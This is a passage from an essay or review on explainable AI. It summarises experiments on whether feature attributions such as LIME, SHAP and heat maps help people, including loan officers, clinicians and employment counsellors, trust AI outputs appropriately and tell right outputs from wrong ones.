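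The loan officer is in a worse position than the students because her screen shows no faithfulness score. The students tended to ignore the score, but they showed some sign of using it when they had no knowledge of their own. Without it, they could have relied only on how convincing the highlighting looked in those cases.

### Taking people's beliefs away

The theorems in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* imply that someone with no beliefs about a task can do no better than accept the model's output every time. Chen and colleagues also tested how people behave in that position. They recruited 242 American adults online and asked them to guess whether various people earned more than \$50,000 a year. An invented model gave an answer and highlighted one of two facts, the person's age or education, as the more important.

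The researchers showed 106 of the participants "feature A" and "feature B" in place of "age" and "education", which left them with little idea of what should matter. These participants accepted 71 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 54 per cent among the 136 who saw the real names. People without relevant knowledge therefore tended to accept the model's answers.

The researchers also tested how people responded when an explanation contradicted their beliefs. They had asked the second group whether age or education mattered more and how each affected income. Seventy people said that education mattered more and that income rises with both. Everyone judged eight invented profiles, four of young people with a master's degree and four of people in their late forties who had left school early. The table shows the four versions for the young graduate, but the percentages also include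 the corresponding versions for the older person.

| The model's answer | Feature highlighted | Participants who accepted the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Above \$50,000 | Education | 91% |
| Above \$50,000 | Age | 84% |
| Below \$50,000 | Age | 25% |
| Below \$50,000 | Education | 22% |

Chen and colleagues point out that only the first two rows isolate the effect of the explanation, because the answer is the same in both and only the explanation differs. Acceptance falls from 91 per cent in the first row to 84 per cent in the second. Seventy people judged two profiles of each kind, which makes 140 judgements per row, so the acceptances fell from 127 to 117. The difference is significant (p = 0.017), but it is only ten judgements. Acceptance is much lower in the last two rows, at 25 per cent or less, but there the answer changes too. Someone who thinks education matters most will expect the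 graduate to earn more than \$50,000, so she would reject those answers even if she never looked at the highlighting.

The participants were mostly reacting to whether the answer fitted their beliefs. The loan officer may be doing the same. If she has read the file and expects a refusal, she will probably accept "refuse" whether the list puts income first or something she considers less important, and she may then remember the list as her reason. To find out what its lists contribute, a bank would have to show officers the same recommendation with different lists. Chen and colleagues used invented profiles, so they had no real incomes with which to check whether the participants were right to accept an answer.

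*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, February 2026) tested explanations written in prose. Its 205 participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they trusted an AI's answers to 40 questions in fields such as medicine, law and mathematics. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations, while 30 were wrong and had explanations that a language model had written to be convincing. Participants also said what each rating mainly rested on. When it was the explanation, they trusted right and wrong answers almost equally (4.59 and 4.53). When it was their prior knowledge, trust was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. Trust in wrong answers was therefore about the same in both cases, and prior knowledge mainly went with greater trust in right answers. Since every persuasive explanation came with a wrong answer, the experiment cannot show whether people were reacting to the persuasion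 or to the error. It also did not test attributions. One style of explanation was called "feature attribution", but it was a sentence mentioning considerations such as a client's age and income, and nobody had calculated what the model used.

### Counsellors' confidence at six job centres

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, studied SHAP with professionals doing their usual work. Counsellors at a public employment agency in Europe rate each newly registered person's risk of being unemployed for a year or more as low, medium or high. Between October 2019 and June 2020, counsellors at six job centres saw a model's assessment, which they could keep or change, before making their own. At three randomly chosen centres, they also saw the six features SHAP ranked most important. All the counsellors then rated their confidence in the final assessment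 from 1 to 5.

Wan and colleagues wanted to know whether confidence depended on how well SHAP's features matched the ones the counsellors themselves thought important. They did not ask the counsellors about this. Instead, they fitted a statistical model to the final assessments and found seven features that best accounted for them, including age, a welfare subsidy and previous long-term unemployment. They then compared cases where at least four of SHAP's six features were among these seven with cases where none were. They could do this for all six centres, since SHAP's ranking can be worked out whether or not a counsellor sees it. Their regression gives these averages:

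| | Counsellor did not see SHAP's list | Counsellor saw the list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features matched | 3.88 | 3.63 | −0.25 |
| Four or more matched | 3.73 | 3.77 | +0.03 |

The two differences are 0.28 of a point apart. Nearly all of this gap comes from counsellors who became less confident when the list contained nothing they considered important. Seeing a list that matched hardly raised confidence, although Wan and colleagues describe the result as confirmation bias and say that agreement with the explanation gives the counsellor unwarranted confidence. The gap also depends on comparing extreme cases. It was only 0.03 when the researchers compared cases with four or more matches to all cases with two or fewer.

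A counsellor may have been right to lose confidence when she saw that the model had relied on none of the factors she considered important. The comparison cannot settle this because it covers only confidence, not which people went on to be unemployed for a year. It is also uncertain how well the seven features represent what the counsellors believed before they saw the model's assessment, because the researchers inferred them from decisions the counsellors made afterwards. Other differences between the centres could also matter, since there were only six, although Wan and colleagues reply that such differences would not explain why the gap grows as the contrast in matching features increases.

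One of their results shows that agreeing with a list is different from accepting the output. Wan and colleagues also identified features, such as a lack of education beyond the ninth grade, that tended to make counsellors raise the model's risk level. When a counsellor had raised the level and SHAP's list included at least two of these features, seeing the list increased her confidence by about 0.18 of a point. Although the list described how the model had reached its assessment, it made her more confident in overruling that assessment. Similarly, if the model recommended accepting an applicant but "existing debt" appeared on the list as a factor against him, the loan officer might feel surer that the bank should refuse him.

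### Explanations that change what people believe

The experiments described so far used people's beliefs as a fixed standard for judging explanations, but explanations can also change those beliefs. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) reports two studies in which people made decisions with money at stake. Some participants decided on their own, some saw a model's predictions, and some saw predictions with feature-based explanations. In the first study, laypeople played an abstract investment game. In the second, property professionals estimated the listing prices of real German apartments.

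The 2021 working paper of *Expl(AI)ned*, which used LIME, reports that people who saw explanations shifted the weight they gave each piece of information toward what the explanations showed. They also changed their beliefs about which information was relevant, but asymmetrically, which the paper interprets as confirmation bias. *(Tho)roughly Explained*, a summary of the project by SAFE, a finance research institute in Frankfurt, adds that people were inclined to apply the patterns they had learned to other domains. It warns that in an extreme case this could encourage discrimination.

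Learning from a model that weighs the information well may make a person better at the task, but it also makes her later agreement less informative. Suppose a loan officer used to think that credit history mattered most, but after reading hundreds of lists headed by income, she now thinks income does. She will agree with most of the lists, including those for mistaken recommendations. At first she was comparing the model with her own experience, but now she is partly comparing it with beliefs she learned from it.

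Asymmetric learning can also make people more certain when the evidence is balanced. Suppose the officer is 70 per cent sure that income matters more than credit history. She sees ten lists, five with income first and five with credit history first. If each list should multiply or divide her odds by 1.5, the ten cancel out and she should still be 70 per cent sure. But if she gives the five unwelcome lists only half their proper weight, her odds rise from about 2.3 to 1 to about 6.4 to 1, and she ends up 87 per cent sure. Her confidence can keep rising as she reads more balanced sets of lists, whether or not her original belief was true.

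### Bias or sound inference

People can have good reason to favour explanations that match their beliefs. A surveyor who has good grounds to believe that a room is about five metres long, and who knows that instruments sometimes fail, reasons well if she doubts a laser reading of two metres and accepts one of 5.1 metres. Similarly, a loan officer with sound beliefs about what predicts default has some reason to trust a model more when the features listed in its explanation match those beliefs, provided that such matches are more common when the output is right than when it is wrong.

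It might seem that the officer must be biased if her trust depends heavily on agreement. The earlier Bayesian example shows why this is a mistake. Compare two officers who use the model from that example, where the correct probabilities were 0.86 after agreement and 0.50 after disagreement:

| | After agreeing with the list | After disagreeing | Average over 1,000 recommendations | Recommendations that are right |
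|---|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 80% |
| Second officer | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 80% |

Agreeing with the list raises the first officer's confidence by 36 percentage points and the second officer's by only 15. But the first officer's confidence is correct, while the second officer is overconfident whether or not she agrees, because she is too easily reassured by lists she likes and makes excuses for those she does not. An experiment that measured only how much agreement changes trust would wrongly identify the first officer as the biased one.

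In the job centres, disagreement lowered the counsellors' confidence by much more than agreement raised it, which is also what happens to the first officer. Wan and colleagues could be right that the counsellors were biased, but the pattern they found is equally consistent with sound reasoning.

To distinguish the two, an experimenter would first need to find out what participants believe before they see any explanations, preferably by asking them. Using cases with known outcomes, she would then count how often the explanations match those beliefs when the model is right and when it is wrong. These counts determine how much agreement should change a participant's confidence. Finally, she would ask for that confidence as a probability, after agreement and after disagreement, and compare it with the share of outputs that were right. A rating from "reject" to "recommend" cannot be compared with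 that share, because no particular rating is correct for a model that is right four times in five.

To test whether trust follows quality, an experimenter could also vary the quality of the model, as Jacovi, Miller and colleagues suggest. Lakkaraju and Bastani used a single model, and *Is Ignorance Bliss?* told participants that all the models were equally accurate, so neither experiment could have found such a link. Of the experiments described here, only the comparison of the two religion classifiers clearly found one, and its participants chose between the models after seeing both. The loan officer has only one model and no second explanation to compare.

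Participants may not be at fault when their trust fails to follow quality. The law students who trusted a model that used race were given misleading evidence and could not have discovered this from what they saw. The doctors who preferred agreeable highlighting beside a score of 0.05 had the relevant information but gave it too little weight. Better training might have helped the doctors, but the law students needed an accurate explanation or the chance to test the model themselves.

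## Studies of whether attributions help people tell right outputs from wrong ones

The loan officer's decisions are more informative than her trust ratings, which do not show whether she trusts the model when she should. If the list of factors gives her good grounds for believing the model's outputs, it should help her accept more of the right recommendations, fewer of the wrong ones, or both. Researchers test this by giving people cases with known answers and comparing which outputs they accept with and without an attribution.

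### Accepting more outputs and accepting the right ones

Suppose again that 800 of the model's 1,000 recommendations are right. Without a list, the officer accepts 640 of the right ones and 120 of the wrong ones. When she rejects a recommendation, she does the opposite, so rejecting a wrong one gives a correct decision. A merely reassuring list might lead her to accept half of the recommendations she would otherwise have rejected, whether or not they were right. An informative list would help her tell the right recommendations from the wrong ones.

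| | Right recommendations accepted (of 800) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 200) | Share of accepted recommendations that are right | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 640 | 120 | 84% | 720 |
| Reassuring list | 720 | 160 | 82% | 760 |
| Informative list | 720 | 80 | 90% | 840 |
| Accepting everything | 800 | 200 | 80% | 800 |

The reassuring list improves her decisions because most of the recommendations she had been rejecting were right. But a recommendation she accepts is now slightly less likely to be right than before, so the list has not given her a better reason to believe the recommendations she accepts. She would make even more correct decisions if she accepted every recommendation without opening a file. Only the informative list produces complementary performance, because with it she makes 840 correct decisions and the model alone makes 800.

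An experiment that reports only that people decided better with explanations cannot show whether the list of features helped them tell right outputs from wrong ones or merely reassured them. It has to count right and wrong outputs separately and include a comparison group that sees the same outputs without explanations. This test measures only what the list adds, so an officer whose list failed it could still be justified in believing the outputs because of the model's record.

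### Highlighted words and the model's confidence

Many early experiments reported that explanations helped people decide. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, re-examined eight of them and found none in which people working with a model were more accurate than both the people alone and the model alone. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with a model that explained its answers, but the model alone was right 87 per cent of the time. The explanations may only have made people defer to a model that was much better than they were.

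The team therefore chose tasks at which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Each participant in the review tasks judged 50 reviews, 42 of which the model got right. Participants earned a bonus if they were right more than 90 per cent of the time, so always following the model would not earn it. One group worked alone, and another saw the model's answer and its confidence. In the review tasks, a third group also saw the words that LIME had scored as most important to the answer. Each group had about 100 people.

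People judging the beer reviews were right 82 per cent of the time on their own, 89 per cent when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw LIME's highlighting. The highlighting made no significant difference to overall accuracy for beer or book reviews. For beer, it made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The law questions showed the same pattern, but the explanations were short arguments that the researchers had condensed from a preparation book or written themselves, so those results are not evidence about attributions.

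The book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about one, people with highlighting did 5 per cent better than people who saw only the model's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were easy to spot. Participants learned the right answer after every review, so a few obvious mistakes could have taught them to rely on the model less.

The confidence figure was a hard baseline to beat because people could already use it to spot many of the model's likely mistakes. The model got 24 of the 25 beer reviews it was most confident about right, but only 18 of the other 25. A reader who doubted every answer with confidence below about 89 per cent would have doubted seven of the eight mistakes. To be useful, the highlighting had to help her find the eighth mistake or work out which of the doubted answers were wrong, beyond what she could tell from reading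 the review herself.

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with those answers less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting an answer helps only if the person can find the right one. Replacing the words LIME selected with phrases a researcher picked by hand did not significantly improve accuracy either, although participants liked these explanations better. In the beer task, 70 per cent of those who saw the hand-picked phrases rated the model's help as useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence.

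### Clinicians shown a biased model

An explanation might be most valuable when a model is badly wrong for a reason an expert would recognise. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a trade publication, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. The explanations were heat maps over the patient's chest X-ray.

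Some of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models that the team had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The clinicians' accuracy without any model was about 73 per cent. The changes in the table come from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, except for the last figure, which comes from MDedge, a medical news service.

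| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age. This is the earlier watermark case with trained clinicians in the doctor's place. The highlighting should have been a defeater, because clinicians know that thin bones are not a sign of pneumonia. Yet it restored only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians had lost because of the biased model. Much of the lost accuracy came from diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

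The clinicians may not have realised what the highlighting meant. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand "what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself". Someone who expects the model to be detecting pneumonia may take a patch of colour over a bone as a slightly misplaced mark on the lung, rather than a sign that the model is estimating the patient's age. A list with "age" at the top would have been easier to interpret.

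Unlike the highlighted words in the beer reviews, the heat maps do not seem to have made people more willing to follow a wrong answer. People were slightly more accurate with the heat maps for both kinds of model. The trial is therefore better evidence that attributions can fail to warn people about a wrong answer than that they persuade people to accept one. It was also an online survey, whereas clinicians treating a real patient could have ordered further tests or asked a colleague.

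### Why people give up right answers

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied how people use explanations by asking 26 participants to think aloud while using them. Most had experience with machine learning. Half guessed whether someone earned more than \$50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. The others guessed people's professions from short biographies. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then again with a model's answers, 10 of which were right.

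For eight of the cases, the participant also saw a LIME attribution. For the other eight, the participant saw the two most similar people in the training data, along with what the model had answered about them and what the truth was. With attributions, people were right 60.6 per cent of the time about incomes and 64.4 per cent about professions, much as they had been alone (61.1 and 60.0). With the similar examples, they reached 71.1 and 71.2 per cent, better than either they or the model had done alone. The results differ most in the cases where the model was wrong:

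| Change in accuracy from working alone, in percentage points | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes, with attributions | +13 | −23 |
| Professions, with attributions | +22 | −24 |
| Incomes, with similar examples | +18 | −3 |
| Professions, with similar examples | +17 | +1 |

(The paper labels these figures as standard errors, but some are negative, which a standard error cannot be, and they match the overall changes if one reads them as effects.)

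There were only two possible answers about income, so a fall in accuracy when the model was wrong means that people agreed with more of its wrong answers. With attributions, their agreement rose by 13 points when the model was right and by 23 points when it was wrong, so they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the sample was small, neither change was statistically significant at the usual level, and the researchers call the numbers exploratory. No group saw the model's answers without an explanation, so some of the increase may have come from seeing the answers, not from the attributions. Comparing attributions with similar examples is more informative because both came with the model's answers.

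The recordings help to explain the contrast. In 31 cases, a participant who had been right alone saw a wrong answer from the model with an attribution. In 18 of them, the participant ended up with a wrong answer. Chen, Liao and colleagues give the reasons:

- In eight cases, the participant admitted having little idea of the answer and deferred to the model.
- In six, the participant found the attribution agreeable.
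- In four, the participant disagreed with the attribution, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, and followed the model anyway.

Agreement with the listed factors therefore accounts for only a third of these errors. More often, people accepted the output because they had no clear objection. One participant studied an attribution for a long time, said that it "doesn't seem unbelievable", and relied on the model because the occupation was unfamiliar. An officer who is unsure about an applicant might do the same with her list. But if she doesn't know enough to object to a bad list, her failure to object is no evidence that the list is good.

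Attributions also led participants to abandon a right answer in six of the 95 cases where the model gave the same answer, mostly because they disagreed with details such as the exact weight of a feature. This never happened in the 88 corresponding cases where participants saw similar examples instead.

Some participants who overruled the model had a strong view of the answer, like one who knew that truck drivers can be well paid. Others objected to how the explanation treated a feature, or noticed a sign that the model was unreliable in that case. The attributions contained one such sign that people rarely used, which was that the scores for and against an answer sometimes nearly cancelled out. The researchers counted a case as balanced if the difference between the two totals was in the lowest quarter. By their counts, the scores were balanced in 41 of the 78 cases where the model was wrong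 (53 per cent) and in 23 of the 130 where it was right (18 per cent).

Evidence of that strength would be useful to the loan officer. If her model is right 80 per cent of the time, a balanced list should lower her probability that the recommendation is right from 0.80 to about 0.57, whether or not she approves of the factors on it. But participants mentioned this sign only twice in the 31 cases above. A balanced list probably also means that the model's estimate was close to its threshold, and if so, a confidence figure would give her much of the same information more plainly.

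The similar examples gave a much clearer sign of when the model was wrong. In all 23 cases where the model had been wrong about both similar people, it was also wrong about the new person. Such examples include true outcomes, which LIME and SHAP do not use, so a user can learn something new from them about the model's mistakes. A bank could show its officers how similar past applicants had turned out, but almost all its examples would be people it had accepted.

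### Pooled results

These experiments differ in their tasks, participants and explanations, so any one of them may be unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), statistically pools the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two working alone. Whether the system explained its outputs made no significant difference.

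This average is weak evidence about attributions. The meta-analysis grouped feature scores with other kinds of explanation, such as examples and written arguments, which may have quite different effects, as the work on incomes and professions suggests. It also compared experiments that used explanations with others that did not, and the two groups differed in other ways. A direct estimate would pool only experiments that showed the same outputs with and without attributions and reported results for right and wrong outputs separately. At least five of the eight earlier experiments that Bansal and colleagues collected scored or highlighted input features. In all eight, the model outperformed people, which makes it hard for any explanation to produce complementary performance.

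### Charts that expose an unfair model

Attributions may make it easier for people to tell that a model is unfair than that one of its outputs is wrong. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 people, most of them with little or no experience of machine learning, a model that recommended approving or refusing loans. In a test set, the model approved 24 per cent of men and 1.4 per cent of women. Each participant saw seven recommendations with one style of chart. Two of the applicants were identical except for their sex, and the model approved only one of them. Participants then answered questions about what the model had done, whether it was biased and how far they trusted it.

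Across six existing explanation styles, including charts from LIME and SHAP, people who understood the model better tended to trust it less. To test whether understanding caused the distrust, the team showed one group a chart of how the output changes as one feature changes, and showed another group a version that also stated the size and direction of each feature's effect. The explicit values raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22, and lowered trust by 0.26.

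In a second experiment, both groups saw charts of the same design, but one group's model was fairer. That group perceived less bias (by 0.33) and trusted its model more (by 0.44). Participants' trust therefore reflected a real difference between the two models, even though nobody compared them side by side. In the experiments on trust described earlier, this was clearly true only of the participants who compared two religion classifiers.

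People trusted the fairer model more, although it was slightly less accurate (79.0 per cent against 81.4). This is reasonable if they were trusting it to treat men and women alike, but that kind of trust would not help justify the loan officer's belief that an applicant is a bad risk.

In a third experiment, the team kept the model the same and compared a simplified chart with a busier one that opened extra graphs when the reader pointed at a feature. People with the busier chart saw less bias in the model and trusted it about 0.2 standard deviations more, though they understood it almost equally well. Whether people liked the result had a larger effect. Trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher when participants expected the model to give them a loan, or thought it would be right to refuse them one. Kaufman and colleagues did not ask anyone to accept or reject recommendations, so it is not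 known whether the people who distrusted the biased model would have identified its mistakes.

### Explanations that let a user check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer, and that this is why explanations so often fail. Suppose a program says that 7,387 is not prime and explains that it is 83 times 89. Anyone can multiply the two numbers and confirm the answer without knowing how the program found them. A feature attribution rarely allows such a check, because its scores describe only the model.

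The trial with biased models fits this account. A heat map over an X-ray does not let a clinician confirm that a patient has pneumonia, and the maps made little difference. The results for the reviews fit it less well. In both beer and book reviews, highlighting can lead a reader to the sentence that settles whether the review is positive. Yet when the model was wrong, highlighting made people more accurate about books and less accurate about beers. Effort may also matter. Chen, Liao and colleagues cite a finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the ease of deferring to the model. A reader who sees a highlighted phrase that supports the model's answer may stop there, even if the review's last line contradicts it.

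The success of the similar examples suggests that Fok and Weld's condition is too strict, at least if "verify" means establishing that the answer is right. The fact that two people with similar jobs earn less than \$50,000 does not prove that a third person does, but it is evidence about that person and about whether the model makes mistakes in such cases. An explanation can therefore help by supplying new evidence about the answer, even if that evidence is inconclusive, but attributions usually supply none.

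On this account, the list helps the loan officer modestly, by showing her which entries are most worth checking. She cannot verify that an applicant will default, even with the list, but she can verify the entries. If "existing debt" adds 12 points and the applicant says he repaid the debt last month, she can ask for a bank statement, correct the file and run the model again. To judge whether the corrected estimate is right, she still depends on the model's record.

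Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, also recommend verification, but by qualified experts who test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Their proposal resembles the Validation View. It would give the officer a better record to rely on, but it would not help her check the applicant in front of her.

Experiments on language models raise the same issue, but they test written explanations and so give no direct evidence about feature attributions. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave science and mathematics problems to people who mostly could not solve them, with 25 people in each of five groups. Half of the model's answers were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 60.4 per cent of the right ones and 54.2 per cent of the wrong ones. With an explanation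 arguing that the answer was correct, they accepted 74.0 and 58.0 per cent. With arguments for and against the answer, they accepted 67.7 and 46.9 per cent. The paper calls the one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative. Its results are more favourable than that description, since the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was 16 points with these explanations and 6 points with answers alone, though it was 21 points with arguments on both sides. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so chance could account for much of the difference between the groups.

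### Attributions at work

Most of these participants were recruited online and paid small amounts to do unfamiliar tasks. Professionals know more about their subject and have stronger reasons to be careful, so they might use attributions better.

Data scientists use attributions to check models before anyone relies on them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using SHAP or a model designed to be readable, and surveyed 197. Few of those they observed could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. Bansal and colleagues cite this work as evidence that explanations can mislead data scientists into trusting a model enough to deploy it, but note that it measured trust by asking people for ratings. The study shows that machine learning experts can misread attributions, but not how often their final judgements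 about a model were wrong or whether they would have judged better without SHAP.

Amarasinghe and colleagues came closer to a direct test in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), working with professional analysts who review online purchases for fraud. An earlier experiment in the same setting had suggested that explanations helped, but it had simplified the analysts' work. When the team repeated it under more realistic conditions, they found no evidence that the explanations were useful. Fraud suits such a test because a bank or shop often learns later whether a purchase was genuine. However, the study covered only one kind of work and may have missed a small benefit.

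Evidence from medicine is plentiful but mostly weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight studies, or 15.7 per cent of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three stages. Working alone, they were right 82.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a SmoothGrad map, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons always saw the map last, so even a larger gain might have come from looking at the scan again. Another of the eight studies surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated explanations highly for clarity and trust. Those ratings do not measure whether the explanations helped anyone reach a correct diagnosis.

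Researchers can isolate the effect of an explanation's content by replacing it with false content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a version of this test in which doctors chose insulin doses with a model's advice. In 10 cases, the researchers shuffled the features and their contributions without telling the doctors, so that the wrong factors appeared to have influenced the dose. The same test would work for the loan officer. If she decides equally well with shuffled lists and real ones, any benefit comes from something other than the lists' information about the model, such as the prompt to take a second look.

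Watching professionals cannot replace such comparisons. An observer who sees the officer read "low income" and accept the refusal does not know what she would have done without the list of factors, and she may not know either. An interview can reveal which factors she found convincing, but not whether they gave her good grounds. That requires checking whether she was right and how often she would have been right without them.

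Outcomes can be hard to interpret even when an employer eventually learns them. For example, a counsellor at a job centre may give extra help to someone she rates as high-risk. If he then finds work, her assessment will look wrong even though it was sound when she made it.

The bank can't see whether refused applicants would have repaid, so it would have to lend to some of them to test the lists properly. It could randomly assign officers to work with or without lists, then lend to a random sample of the people each group refused. If both groups refused about the same share of applicants, and 60 per cent of those refused with lists defaulted compared with 50 per cent of those refused without them, that would be evidence that the lists had helped officers refuse the right people. To detect a difference of that size reliably, the bank would need about 400 such loans in each group, and more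 than half of the borrowers would default.
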